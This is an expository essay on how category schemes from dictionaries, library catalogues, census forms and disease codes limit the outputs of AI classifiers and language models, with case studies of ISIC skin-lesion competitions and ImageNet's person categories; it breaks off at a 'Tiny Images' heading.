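# Inherited category schemes in AI training data and their effect on possible outputs

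## What a category scheme is and how it limits a model's outputs

A category scheme is the set of kinds that a system recognises, with the rules for what belongs to each kind and how the kinds nest. Every AI system works with such schemes, which its developers usually take from dictionaries, library catalogues, census forms, clinical codes and older datasets. Along with the names of the kinds, the developers inherit the scheme's ontology, which is its assumptions about what sorts of things exist and how they relate. The scheme limits what the system can output, however much data or computing power its developers have.

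### A classifier with three answers

A classifier is a program that gives each input a label from a list. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* describes a collection of images that the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) released in 2017. Every image shows a melanoma, a nevus (an ordinary mole) or a seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth). A classifier trained to assign these three labels would give one of them to a photograph of psoriasis, an inflammatory disease, even though none of them is correct.

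The classifier computes a raw score z for each label. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j

With invented scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the calculation runs as follows.

| Label | Score z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.63 |
| Nevus | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| Seborrheic keratosis | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 |

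Dividing by the total (11.76) makes the probabilities sum to 1, so some label always ranks highest, in this case melanoma at 63%. Subtracting 10 from every score would leave all three probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. Very weak evidence for every label can therefore give the same output as very strong evidence for every label. For this reason, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) call softmax confidence a relative score in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*. It ranks the known labels against each other but doesn't show whether any of them fits.

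ISIC (2019), a public competition, asked entrants to sort skin images into nine categories, the last of them "None of the others", but supplied 25,331 training images covering only the first eight. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports that, across the 25 best algorithms, 47.1% of the images from outside those eight categories were classified as one of three cancers, most often basal cell carcinoma, which is pink, like many scars and rashes. Only 11% were correctly classified as "None of the others", about what picking at random from the nine categories would give. The best team had gathered its own pictures of warts, cysts and healthy skin to fill the gap, but the top algorithm still got only 1.6% of the images from outside the eight categories right. In a direct comparison on such images, dermatologists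 scored only 26% and the algorithms 6%.

Some later work avoids the problem. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports results on the same test set after removing the "unknown" images, because its system was designed for eight categories. This removed 2,047 of the 8,238 images, about a quarter. The resulting accuracy figures apply only when every patient's condition falls into one of those eight categories.

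Researchers in open-set recognition build models that can answer "unknown." *Open Horizons* (2025) describes the usual rule, which computes a separate score for how unfamiliar an input is and replaces the top label with "unknown" when that score passes a threshold. The hard part is finding a good score. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) explained the limits of two obvious fixes. Training an "other" category falls short because developers cannot collect examples of everything that might turn up. Rejecting inputs whose top probability is low misses the many unfamiliar inputs that get a high one. Bendale and Boult's method measures how far an input's pattern of scores lies from the average pattern for the winning label, and it doesn't require the known labels' probabilities to sum to 1. It did better than a plain threshold, though they expected it to miss some close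 relatives of known kinds, such as an unlisted species of shark.

The difficulty persists in more capable networks. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on 50 types of aircraft and tested them with 50 others. Replacing an older image network with a stronger one raised accuracy on the known types from 10% to 50%. But among unfamiliar aircraft that received at least 90% confidence, the share accepted as a known type also rose, from 48% to 87%. Their remedy checks whether the winning label has enough similar training examples nearby. It cut that share to 7%, but at that setting the system also rejected 70% of aircraft from the known types. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (2026) found that current methods for models that keep adjusting to new data also struggle to do well on known and unknown categories together.

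### How classifiers and language models learn

To train a classifier, people first give each example a label that serves as its correct answer. Choosing a label also means choosing a category scheme. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same picture of a cat could be labelled "animal", "mammal" or "pet". The network starts with arbitrary internal settings, called weights, and computes a probability for each possible label. A training program compares these probabilities with the example's label, adjusts the weights to make that label more probable, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times. *ProToMEx* (2026) describes the classifier mathematically as approximating a function that maps every possible input to a member of a fixed set of labels. The classifier therefore cannot give an answer outside that set.

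A language model learns from text in much the same way, with whatever comes next as the right answer, so nobody has to label the text by hand. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the one that followed. The final step is usually a softmax again, over a fixed list of many thousands of tokens. The list rules out very little, because tokens can be combined into practically any sentence.

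After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add post-training to shape its answers. They train it on example conversations, then collect ratings of its answers from people or other models and adjust its weights to favour highly rated answers. The definitions of good, harmful and off-topic answers in the raters' instructions become part of what the model learns.

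### Where categories enter a system

Category schemes enter AI systems most visibly through labels. Many systems use a closed label list, a fixed set of answers from which the classifier must choose. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 24 trillion tokens of web text, fixes every category and label in advance so that a single unchanging classifier can be trained to sort the documents. Its formal definition requires each document to have at least one label in every category and makes a second optional.

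Categories also shape the inputs. Most systems that work on records receive a table, and somebody chose its columns and the values each could hold. If a hospital's form has no field for housing, a model that uses only the form cannot directly identify homeless patients. If the form has a housing field with only the values "housed" and "homeless", the model cannot distinguish a patient staying in a shelter from one sleeping on a friend's sofa.

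A model's target variable is the recorded quantity or category it learns to predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe data science projects as a series of difficult translations from vague goals to questions that data can answer. Data can't answer "Which patients need more care?" until someone picks a recorded stand-in for need. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in health care and education about how they choose one. The interviewees mostly worked backwards from the data they had. They weighed a candidate's validity against its simplicity, its cost and how well a model could predict it, and they sometimes switched to another if the first proved hard to predict. A team might use the cost of a patient's past care as a substitute for need, although patients with the same needs can have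 different costs. Construct validity, a term from the social sciences, refers to whether a label or score measures what it is said to measure. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide from a software project on fairness, traces many harms to the choice of target variable.

Test data also has categories, and developers can compare accuracy only between groups that the data records. The ISIC images were labeled with the patient's age and sex but not skin tone, so Combalia and colleagues could not report whether the algorithms did worse on dark skin.

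Language models can also be given categories in ordinary language. A company might write a prompt telling a chatbot to file each complaint under "billing", "delivery" or "other". This is a closed list of labels, even though the model could have described the complaint in a paragraph. Rating forms also impose categories during post-training. A form with boxes only for accuracy and politeness gives developers no separate measure of anything else.

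### Excluded outputs, lost distinctions and defaults

An **excluded output** is an answer the system has no means of giving, such as psoriasis for the three-label classifier above. The nine-label ISIC systems failed in a slightly different way. They could output "none of the others", but the organisers had supplied no examples of that category to learn from.

A **lost distinction** is a difference between two kinds that the output cannot show because they share a label. Suppose a patient has disease A with probability 0.30 and disease B with probability 0.10, and the scheme puts both under one coarse label, a label that covers several kinds whose differences matter for the use. The probability of a coarse label is the sum of the probabilities of its subclasses, the distinct kinds inside it, so the model outputs 0.40. A doctor who receives only that number cannot recover the two probabilities,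 because other pairs, such as 0.20 and 0.20, have the same sum. Merging can also change which label is most probable. If a third disease, C, has probability 0.35, it ranks first when every disease has its own label but second when A and B are merged.

A model may internally distinguish things that its output categories merge. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took a standard set of images in ten classes, merged the classes in pairs and trained a network on the five resulting labels. They then split the images under each merged label into two clusters, based on their similarity in the network's last internal layer, and trained a simple classifier on those clusters. It recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy, close to what the same kind of network achieves when trained on all ten. This was a favourable case, because the pairs were arbitrary (airplanes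 with dogs, cats with ships) and the researchers knew to look for two groups under each label. Two diseases that share a clinical code may look far more alike.

Coarse labels can also change how a network represents images internally. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks on as few as eight broad classes. Compared with training on 1,000 classes, this produced representations that separated the broad groups more widely and better matched people's judgements of which objects look alike, so they were not just less detailed versions of the 1,000-class ones. Mehta and Bonner add that recognising fine categories clearly takes further learning. Whether a particular distinction survives training on a particular coarse label therefore has to be tested, and even if it does survive, a user who receives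 only the output cannot use it.

A **default** is the answer or framing that a model gives unless the user asks for another. For example, a language model asked to describe a wedding might give a church wedding a probability of 0.70, a registry office 0.20 and a Hindu ceremony 0.10. If the software always takes the most probable continuation, the model will describe a church wedding every time. Users can still request the alternatives, so defaults matter more than excluded outputs for chatbots. However, a default still limits people who do not know what to request. Post-training can strengthen or shift defaults.

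### Bad schemes, skewed samples and wrong labels

A system can fail on a group of cases even when its category scheme is sound. Imagining unlimited data, drawn fairly from the real population and labelled correctly under the existing scheme, can help identify the source of a failure. Such data would reduce or eliminate errors caused by skewed sampling or wrong labels, but it would not add a missing category.

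Skewed sampling probably explains one of the ISIC results. On pictures from one of the Vienna sources, the 25 best algorithms identified 99% of the moles and none of the melanomas, although both labels were on the list. Combalia and colleagues attributed the disparity to the uneven mix of moles and melanomas from different sources. The overall scores also allow a rough separation of the effect of missing categories from other causes. Median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each category, was 0.68 on the Vienna images and 0.49 on the more varied Barcelona images with the same eight labels, so missing categories cannot explain that drop. Adding the diseases outside the list lowered the figure to 0.42. This second drop was smaller partly because total failure on one of nine categories can remove only a ninth of the score, however many patients belong to that category.

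*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of wrong labels from a set of bone and joint X-rays labelled either "normal" or "abnormal". A radiologist who reviewed the images found that only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". The rest were labelled "normal", although the scheme had the right category for them. However, the researchers suspect that radiologists leave out findings they consider unimportant. If so, part of the problem is that the scheme never specified how much wear counts as abnormal. In practice the faults overlap, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

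### Why systems need categories at all

People still need categories to count and compare things, so it is a practical problem when a taxonomy leaves something out. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, a critique of image collections such as ImageNet, write that declaring a taxonomy "brings some things into existence while rendering others invisible", and that datasets inherit the shortcomings of the taxonomies they adopt. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a good average score can conceal poor results on a small group of patients, and that the test is falsely reassuring as long as nobody has labelled that group. Some X-ray models have failed in this way. A patient who wants to contest a diagnosis, or a group that suspects a system of treating it worse, also needs a name for what went wrong and a record that uses it.

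Finer categories take more work to define and label, and they do not always improve the model. Pirovano and colleagues compared networks trained on eight fine classes with networks trained only on the two broad groups those classes form, and scored both on the broad groups. On a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the fine labels helped when training data was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful, because the small network used some of its capacity to learn boundaries that the broad task did not need. A hospital that only wants to know whether to refer a patient may do well with two labels, as long as it does not later use the same output to choose a treatment.

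## Catalogues, censuses and early arguments about categories in computers, 1876–1999

Librarians, census officials and physicians created many of the category schemes that later reached AI systems. They designed these schemes to shelve books, divide seats in a legislature and compare death rates. Each scheme left out things that its first users did not need or did not think to record.

### Library shelves

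Melvil Dewey devised his decimal classification for the library of Amherst College in Massachusetts and described it in *A Classification and Subject Index* (1876). Each book received a three-digit number that gave its subject and its place on the shelf. The first digit stood for one of nine classes, the second for a division of that class and the third for a section. In 513, for example, the 5 stood for natural science, the 1 for mathematics and the 3 for geometry. Dewey admitted that dividing every subject into nine was "absurd" in theory, but it allowed the finest sorting possible with three digits. Chess and the entire history of England each had one section. He wrote that he had never attempted a satisfactory classification of all knowledge.

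Seven of Dewey's nine divisions of theology covered the Bible and Christianity, one covered natural theology, and the last held every other religion. Brahmanism and Buddhism shared the number 294, so readers could not tell from the number alone which of them a book was about. Dewey also listed Mormonism among the non-Christian religions. A library could separate Brahmanism from Buddhism by adding a fourth digit, but moving a misplaced category such as Mormonism to another branch required redrawing the scheme.

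Dewey invited users to propose changes to his scheme. OCLC, the library cooperative that now edits it, offers an optional arrangement of the religion class by period and region to reduce the class's Christian bias. Each library decides whether to renumber its own books. *Increase religious equity by reclassifying Dewey 200s* (Jaquith, Kyrios and colleagues, 2024) describes two libraries that did.

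The Library of Congress began a separate scheme in 1898 for its own collection, and libraries around the world later adopted it. *Let's Not Homosexualize the Library Stacks* (Adler, 2015) uses the Library's letters to trace how it treated books about gay and lesbian people. The first printed edition of the relevant shelf class, in 1910, put homosexuality under "Abnormal sex relations" and cited *Psychopathia Sexualis*, a nineteenth-century catalogue of sexual disorders, as an example. The card catalogue, which used a separate list of subject headings, filed such books under "Sexual perversion". "Homosexuality" became a heading in 1946, with a cross-reference linking it to "Sexual perversion".

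The headings also could not show that a book was about gay politics. A task force of the American Library Association complained, and in February 1972 C. Sumner Spalding, the Library's assistant director for cataloguing, agreed that "Homosexuality" was far too broad for books about a struggle for justice. In his letter, reproduced in the University of Illinois Library's *Lots of Love (of both the revolutionary and non-revolutionary kind)*, he also announced a new heading, "Gay Liberation Movement". That year the Library also replaced "Sexual perversion" with "Sexual deviation", removed the cross-references from it to "Homosexuality", and stopped listing homosexuality as a subtopic of the abnormal class. It made these changes before the American Psychiatric Association took homosexuality off its list of disorders.

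Spalding nevertheless denied that cataloguers establish usage. He thought they followed authoritative current terms and so could never lead social change. This rule is reasonable for a shared catalogue, because readers have to be able to guess the heading. Adler objects that the Library chose which authorities to follow. It chose psychiatrists, although it had long held books by writers such as Edward Carpenter, who wrote from experience and rejected the label "perversion".

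The new shelf scheme changed the indentation of a printed list but did not move the books. In 1989 a reader at the University of Washington found books about gay men and lesbians beside books on child molestation. A Library official called the placement "an accident of classification". A later outline in *The old and the prudish* still lists "Sexual deviations" at HQ71–72, just before the numbers for bisexuality and homosexuality. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen compare the old class with the hierarchy of ImageNet, an image collection that took its categories from the WordNet dictionary.

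### Census forms and disease codes

The United States Constitution required a census every ten years to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population for this purpose, so the first census, in 1790, listed enslaved people separately. It also separated free white people from all other free people. Congress and census officials changed the racial categories many times afterwards, and until 1960 the census taker usually decided which category applied to each person.

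In 1977 the US Office of Management and Budget set standard racial categories for all federal agencies. The government had once counted people by race to administer slavery, but agencies now needed comparable figures to detect discrimination and enforce civil rights laws. The directive warned against treating the categories as scientific. The census still asked for a single race, so a person with a black mother and a white father could not report both. The 2000 census was the first to accept more than one answer, and about 6.8 million people chose more than one. Its figures are hard to compare with those from 1990, when people did not have that option.

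The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) began as a list of causes of death. Jacques Bertillon, a Paris statistician, presented it to the International Statistical Institute in 1893 so that countries could compare their figures. Governments revised the list about once a decade, and in 1948 the World Health Organization took it over and added nonfatal illnesses and injuries. Its member states approve each major revision, so doctors and patients can influence the codes only indirectly.

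American hospitals later used a national version of the ninth revision to bill insurers. Its codes for a broken wrist did not record which wrist was broken. The side hardly matters when counting deaths, but without it a researcher cannot always tell a second fracture from further treatment of the first. Developers of medical AI often use billing codes as labels because hospitals have already assigned them, and the models inherit such gaps. The American version of the tenth revision added left and right.

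### What a program can represent

In the 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists began to argue about the categories they were writing into software. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, Flores and Winograd (1986) argued that every technology grows out of unspoken assumptions about human nature and work, and that using it changes what people do. They wrote that "in designing tools we are designing ways of being." For instance, a calendar program that offers only one-hour slots encourages an office to hold one-hour meetings.

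Thomas Gruber, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted programs written by different teams to exchange knowledge, which required a shared vocabulary. *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing* (Gruber, 1993) borrowed the word "ontology" from philosophy and defined it as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", meaning a written statement of a program's assumptions. Gruber added that for AI systems, "what 'exists' is that which can be represented." He wanted designers to judge an ontology by how well it served its purpose instead of by whether it seemed natural or true.

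One of Gruber's examples shows how a fixed list can block later uses. A first draft defined a physical quantity as a number paired with a unit, and the unit had to be the metre, second, kilogram, ampere, kelvin, mole or candela. A program using this definition could not represent a length in feet. It could not represent a speed at all, because metres per second was not on the list. The second draft replaced the list with a general class, "unit of measure", to which users could add members.

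He also recommended defining only the terms that programs need to share, so that each user could add more specific ones without revising the existing definitions. This works well when a programmer can write a definition of the new term, such as "foot", but a trained classifier usually needs examples of a new category before it can recognize it.

### The argument over The Coordinator

The Coordinator was an office message program based on Flores and Winograd's ideas. It drew on speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle treated requests, promises and similar utterances as actions. The sender chose a message type from a short menu, wrote the content in ordinary text and entered any relevant dates. Suppose Ann requests a report by Friday. Ben can promise it, decline or propose another day. If he promises it, he later reports that it is finished, and Ann declares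 herself satisfied. The program tracked each commitment and warned users when one was at risk.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993) that The Coordinator imposed discipline on office workers in the name of helping them. Studies of recorded conversation had found that speakers and listeners work out together what a remark counts as. "Are you busy on Thursday?" can become an invitation, a request or small talk, depending on the reply. The Coordinator made the sender decide beforehand what a message counted as, and kept a record that others could later use to hold the sender to account. Its designers called distinctions such as requesting and promising simple and universal. They also reported that the program had done best where users were already confident of their position and power, which Suchman took as a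 sign that it reproduced the existing order.

Suchman compared the program's users with teenagers the sociologist Harvey Sacks had studied in the 1960s. Adults had classed them as "teenagers", but some called themselves "hotrodders" and enforced their own rules about who counted as one. Suchman saw refusing an imposed category or inventing another as a form of resistance.

A journal republished her paper in 1994 with a reply. *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination* (Winograd, 1994) compared message types to bookkeeping. Winograd's grandfather had run a small business by putting customers' money in his pocket and paying suppliers out of it. As the business grew, he needed systematic records, and the tax authorities wanted them too. A company with 10,000 employees could not function if each of them kept accounts in their own way. Winograd argued that shared categories make new kinds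 of cooperation possible because they let people who never meet make agreements and carry them out. He denied that the message types were a complete account of human conversation. He wrote that programs needed fixed types and that the designer's task was to find out where they were useful.

His experience suggested that these systems suited some workplaces much better than others. They had been far more successful at managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than at organising researchers' work in a telecommunications laboratory. He agreed with Suchman that the people whose work a scheme describes must help design it, and that it is dangerous to believe any scheme captures everything that matters to them.

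In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) accepted in turn that categories can enable people as well as constrain them. She still asked who defines the categories, and for whom. Winograd had described the goal as effective coordination, but managers and staff may want different things from coordination, so someone has to choose how to measure success.

Neither Winograd nor Suchman had a controlled comparison. Winograd relied on experience with products built on his own ideas. Suchman relied mainly on the designers' writings and on field reports that users ignored parts of the program. The bookkeeping analogy supports the need for shared records, but it fits money better than conversation. Ten dollars is the same amount in any ledger, whereas labelling a hint as a "request" can change what the recipient is expected to do. Winograd's reply therefore doesn't answer Suchman's question about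 who decides, although a large firm still needs some common types to track commitments.

Winograd's premise that software needs senders to declare their requests no longer holds, because a language model can infer that an unlabelled message contains one. The company still chooses which types of message to track, and the sender may now never learn which type the software assigned.

### How schemes disappear from view and change people

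*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, explains how choices about categories become hard to see, with examples from the International Classification of Diseases, nursing and apartheid. Once forms, computer fields and staff training all use the same codes, changing one code means changing all three, and new statistics can no longer be compared directly with those from earlier decades. New staff learn the codes and stop noticing that anyone chose them. People notice the scheme again when it breaks down or when they do not fit its categories.

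Under apartheid, South African officials assigned everyone a race, which determined where they could live and whom they could marry. They sometimes put members of the same family into different categories. Nurses in Iowa, by contrast, classified their own work, listing hundreds of nursing tasks so that hospital records would include work that had gone uncounted. Bowker and Star pointed out that managers could use the same records to monitor the nurses.

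The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people, unlike electrons, can also change in response to being classified, which he called a looping effect. One of his main cases, in *Rewriting the Soul* (1995), was multiple personality. Fewer than a dozen cases had been reported in the fifty years before 1972, but by 1986 an estimated 6,000 patients had received the diagnosis. Patients learned from therapists, books and television how someone with the condition was supposed to behave. In a later essay, Hacking wrote that early patients had two or three personalities, and that within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists then adjusted their description of the disorder to fit the new patients.

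Some clinicians replied that their predecessors had missed real cases. That could explain much of the rise in diagnoses, but it explains less well why the symptoms changed. If Hacking was right, labels that were all correct at the time can become outdated because the people they describe have changed.

Barbara Gittings led the librarians' task force in the 1970s. Adler recounts that when Gittings was young, she looked for books about homosexuality under headings such as "sexual perversion" and "half believed" what the headings implied. She later campaigned to change what other gay readers would find in libraries.

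## How a dictionary's nouns became image labels, 1985–2021

ImageNet, the dataset used to train a generation of vision models, got its categories from the WordNet dictionary. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began WordNet in 1985. They first wanted a tool for searching dictionaries by concept instead of alphabetically (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, *Introduction to WordNet*, 1993).

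WordNet sorts words into synsets, groups of synonyms that each stand for one concept. "Board" belongs to two of them, {board, plank} and {board, committee}. Miller and colleagues wrote that synsets "merely signify that the concepts exist", because they expected users to know English already.

Links between synsets form a hierarchy. The editors placed one synset under another if native speakers would accept a sentence such as "A maple is a kind of tree". Each concept inherits the features of the one above it and adds at least one of its own. A maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, so a maple is a plant.

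This test depends on how people talk. English speakers accept that a debtor or a loser is a kind of person, so a good dictionary lists both words, even though a debtor doesn't have to look different from anyone else.

### From nouns to pictures

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) set out to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. The 12 branches finished by then covered animals, plants, vehicles, tools and similar things, but not people. Categories of people were added as the collection grew. It eventually held 14,197,122 images of 21,841 concepts, including 2,832 categories of people, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019).

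The team began with WordNet's list of concepts. It removed those whose definitions contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many insulting words had no such warning and stayed in.

Next, the team typed each synset's words into several image search engines. For "whippet" it also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and it translated its queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate pictures per concept, but only about one search result in ten showed the intended concept.

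To remove the rest, the team hired more than 50,000 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They checked over 160 million candidate pictures. Each worker saw a concept's definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and chose the ones that showed the concept. For each concept, at least ten people voted on a first sample, and the team used their votes to decide how much agreement the remaining pictures needed. A picture with two yes votes and no objections was 97% likely to be right for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat".

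### Why workers could not reject a category

Every worker answered a question of the form "Does this picture show X?" A worker who thought no photograph could show a philanthropist could answer no to every picture, but had no way within the task to say that "philanthropist" was a bad image category.

If workers rejected enough of its candidate pictures, a category could end up almost empty. Deng and colleagues noticed that for some synsets no picture won a majority, and they concluded that those concepts were hard to illustrate. But a category stayed in the collection as long as some of its pictures passed, which was likely with 10,000 candidates. If workers wrongly approved one picture in a hundred, a category that no photograph can show would still collect 100 pictures.

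Yang and colleagues give two further reasons why such categories filled up. People asked whether something is in a picture tend to say yes. Search engines also return the most distinctive pictures for a word, which are the ones workers most easily agree on. The synset "Bahamian" therefore filled with pictures of people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Requiring more votes would not have corrected this, because the workers were agreeing on the costume.

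Accuracy checks could not reveal the problem either. Deng and colleagues reported that 99.7% of the images in a sample of 80 synsets were correctly labeled. The sample came from the mammal and vehicle branches, where most categories can be recognized by sight, and the checkers again judged only whether each picture matched its label.

### "Excavating AI" and ImageNet Roulette

The media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published their essay in September 2019, alongside an exhibition of training images in Milan. They argued that political choices enter an image collection at three layers: the taxonomy, the individual class and the labelled picture.

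Crawford and Paglen pointed out that the taxonomy divided adult bodies into only male and female. It put "hermaphrodite" in a separate branch, under "bisexual", which was under "sensualist". Anyone who used the taxonomy adopted these claims about what kinds of people exist.

They objected that ImageNet's classes treated all nouns alike. "Apple" refers to a visible object, "debtor" to a financial position and "failure" to a judgement, yet each became a folder of pictures. ImageNet even had separate folders for assistant professors and associate professors, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

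At the third layer, labels were applied to pictures of particular people. A picture of a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob", and one of a child in sunglasses was labelled "failure, loser". A dictionary entry for "loser" records that people use the word, but labelling a child's photograph with it makes a claim about that child for which the photograph contains no evidence.

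ImageNet Roulette let the public see the third layer. Its makers trained a standard image classifier on the person categories alone and put it on a website. When someone uploaded a photograph, one program located any faces and the classifier returned a label for each. If there was no face, the classifier labelled the whole scene. Because its output always came from a fixed list of labels, it labelled a face even when the face held no clue to the person's job or character.

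The site spread widely that month. In *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, Ruiz (2019) reported that it labelled an editor at the technology site The Verge a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant". One Black user wrote that it returned only words for his race for every picture he uploaded, and others received racist slurs. Ruiz attributed the results to the prejudices of low-paid online workers. Those workers approved the pictures, but the categories came from WordNet.

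ImageNet Roulette showed that ordinary training methods would reproduce these labels on strangers' faces, but not how often this happened or whether any company used such a classifier. Crawford and Paglen themselves called the project a provocation.

### The ImageNet team's repair

The ImageNet team, including its founders Jia Deng and Fei-Fei Li, began repairing the person categories well before Roulette became famous. In a post on ImageNet's website on 17 September 2019, days after the Milan exhibition opened, Yang and colleagues dated the project to September 2018 and explained that they had disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019.

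In the first step, twelve graduate students from four countries read the 2,832 person synsets and flagged any that might be unsafe. They marked 438, including slurs, as offensive in every context. They marked another 1,155 as sensitive, meaning the label could offend when applied to the wrong person. The sensitive group included "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist".

In the second step, the team assessed whether a picture could show each category. Online workers rated how easily they could form a mental image of each remaining synset, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team discarded ratings from workers who did badly on test questions with obvious answers, averaged the rest, and advised developers to train only on categories that scored 4 or more. "Rock star" scored 4.86 and "cashier" 4.20, while "bookworm" scored 3.77 and "hobbyist" 1.20.

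| Person categories | Number | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After removing unsafe labels | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Also easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The team called the first judgement provisional because words can become more or less offensive over time, and it planned to let the public report more synsets. It also warned that "safe" described only the word, and that a safe label could still be impossible or unethical to infer from someone's appearance.

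The second measure has a construct validity problem, because a category can be easy to imagine but impossible to identify in a photograph. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, perhaps because raters thought of their own daughters, though nothing in a photograph of a woman shows that she is a daughter. Unfamiliar words scored low, perhaps because raters had no example in mind. "Peasant" received 3.36, but "cotter", a Scottish Highland peasant, received only 1.70.

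Yang and colleagues also tested whether a classifier's accuracy could be used to identify the bad categories. They trained a network on 143 of the safe categories, with equal numbers of images for each. Its accuracy was 63.8% on categories that scored 4 or more and 53.0% on the others. The correlation between a category's score and its accuracy was only 0.23, so the scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Selecting categories by accuracy would have kept "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, which scored 2.5 but which the network recognised 89% of the time. Most of its pictures showed ancient artefacts, which look nothing like the people in the other categories.

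### How many models learned the person categories

Researchers who say "ImageNet" usually mean a subset of 1,000 categories that the organisers selected for an annual competition, held from 2010 to 2017. The subset's only categories for people are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A model trained only on this subset cannot label anyone a debtor or a snob, because neither category is in it. Roulette's results are therefore little evidence about the models behind most published ImageNet scores.

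People still appear in the subset under other labels. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) cites a count by the ImageNet team that found at least one face in 17% of the subset's images. Prabhu and Birhane audited the subset and found covertly taken beach photographs under swimwear labels such as "bikini". Using reverse image search, they found the real names of some of the women. Nobody had asked these women for permission, a problem that better categories would not fix.

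Developers also train many models on the full collection before adapting them to other tasks. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 such models in a popular public library. Of these, 24 were trained on the unfiltered 2011 release, 32 on a nearly identical version made by Google, and 6 on a Microsoft version that kept the categories ImageNet's team had removed. Only one was trained on the filtered 2021 release, although developers had trained 20 of the models since it came out.

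Developers often replace the original labels when they adapt a model, so "snob" is no longer a possible output. Luccioni argues in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that the prejudices remain in the model and can affect later uses such as predictive policing. This is plausible, because the adapted model keeps most of what it learned from sorting images into the old categories. But the essay does not measure the effect, and the survey counted training sets without testing how the models behaved.

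### Lyons's criticism and Crawford's answer

Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, accused Crawford and Paglen of wrongly grouping very different collections under the single heading of "training sets". Some, including ImageNet, were downloaded in bulk from the internet, while others came from laboratories that had photographed volunteers with their consent and set terms of use. Lyons had helped to make one of the laboratory sets, the JAFFE set of posed facial expressions, which Crawford and Paglen had used as their main example before turning to ImageNet. He objected that his group had built it to study human perception, and that other researchers only later used it to train classifiers.

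His more serious charge was that the exhibitions displayed the volunteers' faces without their consent. The terms of use did not allow this, and visitors' photographs of the displays spread online. One picture of a volunteer, by then well known in her profession, was on sale at Getty Images until Lyons had it removed. Crawford had said in an interview that people who recognised themselves could ask the exhibition to remove their pictures. Lyons replied that consent is meaningless unless it is given beforehand. In a follow-up, *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, Lyons (2021) complained that a scholarly journal had since reprinted the essay almost unchanged.

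Lyons disclosed that he had an interest in the dispute, and he sympathised with the essay's general aims. His criticism damages the essay's account of laboratory collections and its authority on consent. It does not affect the evidence about ImageNet's person categories, since he did not dispute that the labels were there or that they were demeaning.

Crawford objected to the ImageNet team's repair because deleting terms does not change the practice of classifying people. The essay had already rejected the removal of offensive words as an easy technical fix. Luccioni and Crawford returned to the point five years later, after examining the filtered release. Its 158 remaining kinds of person included "friend" and "stranger", which describe a relation to someone outside the picture. Every image of a "rapper" showed a Black man. The release also still contained 25,593 pictures from deleted categories,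 because ImageNet had filed them under a second label. Some pictures of a "cover girl", for instance, remained under "G-string".

They call the underlying mistake automated essentialism, the assumption that a program can read a fixed identity from someone's appearance. A woman holding a child may not be a mother, and someone hanging up laundry may not be a washerwoman. They would prefer datasets that don't categorize people.

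The argument is convincing for kinship, character and nationality, but weaker where the label describes something visible, as "scuba diver" usually does. Yang and colleagues gave the example of a system that identifies swimmers for lifeguards to watch over. They also asked whether "basketball player" should be replaced by a label for a person interacting with a basketball. Relabeling in this way would remove the claim about who the person is but keep the information that a lifeguard or sports broadcaster needs.

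### Tiny Images

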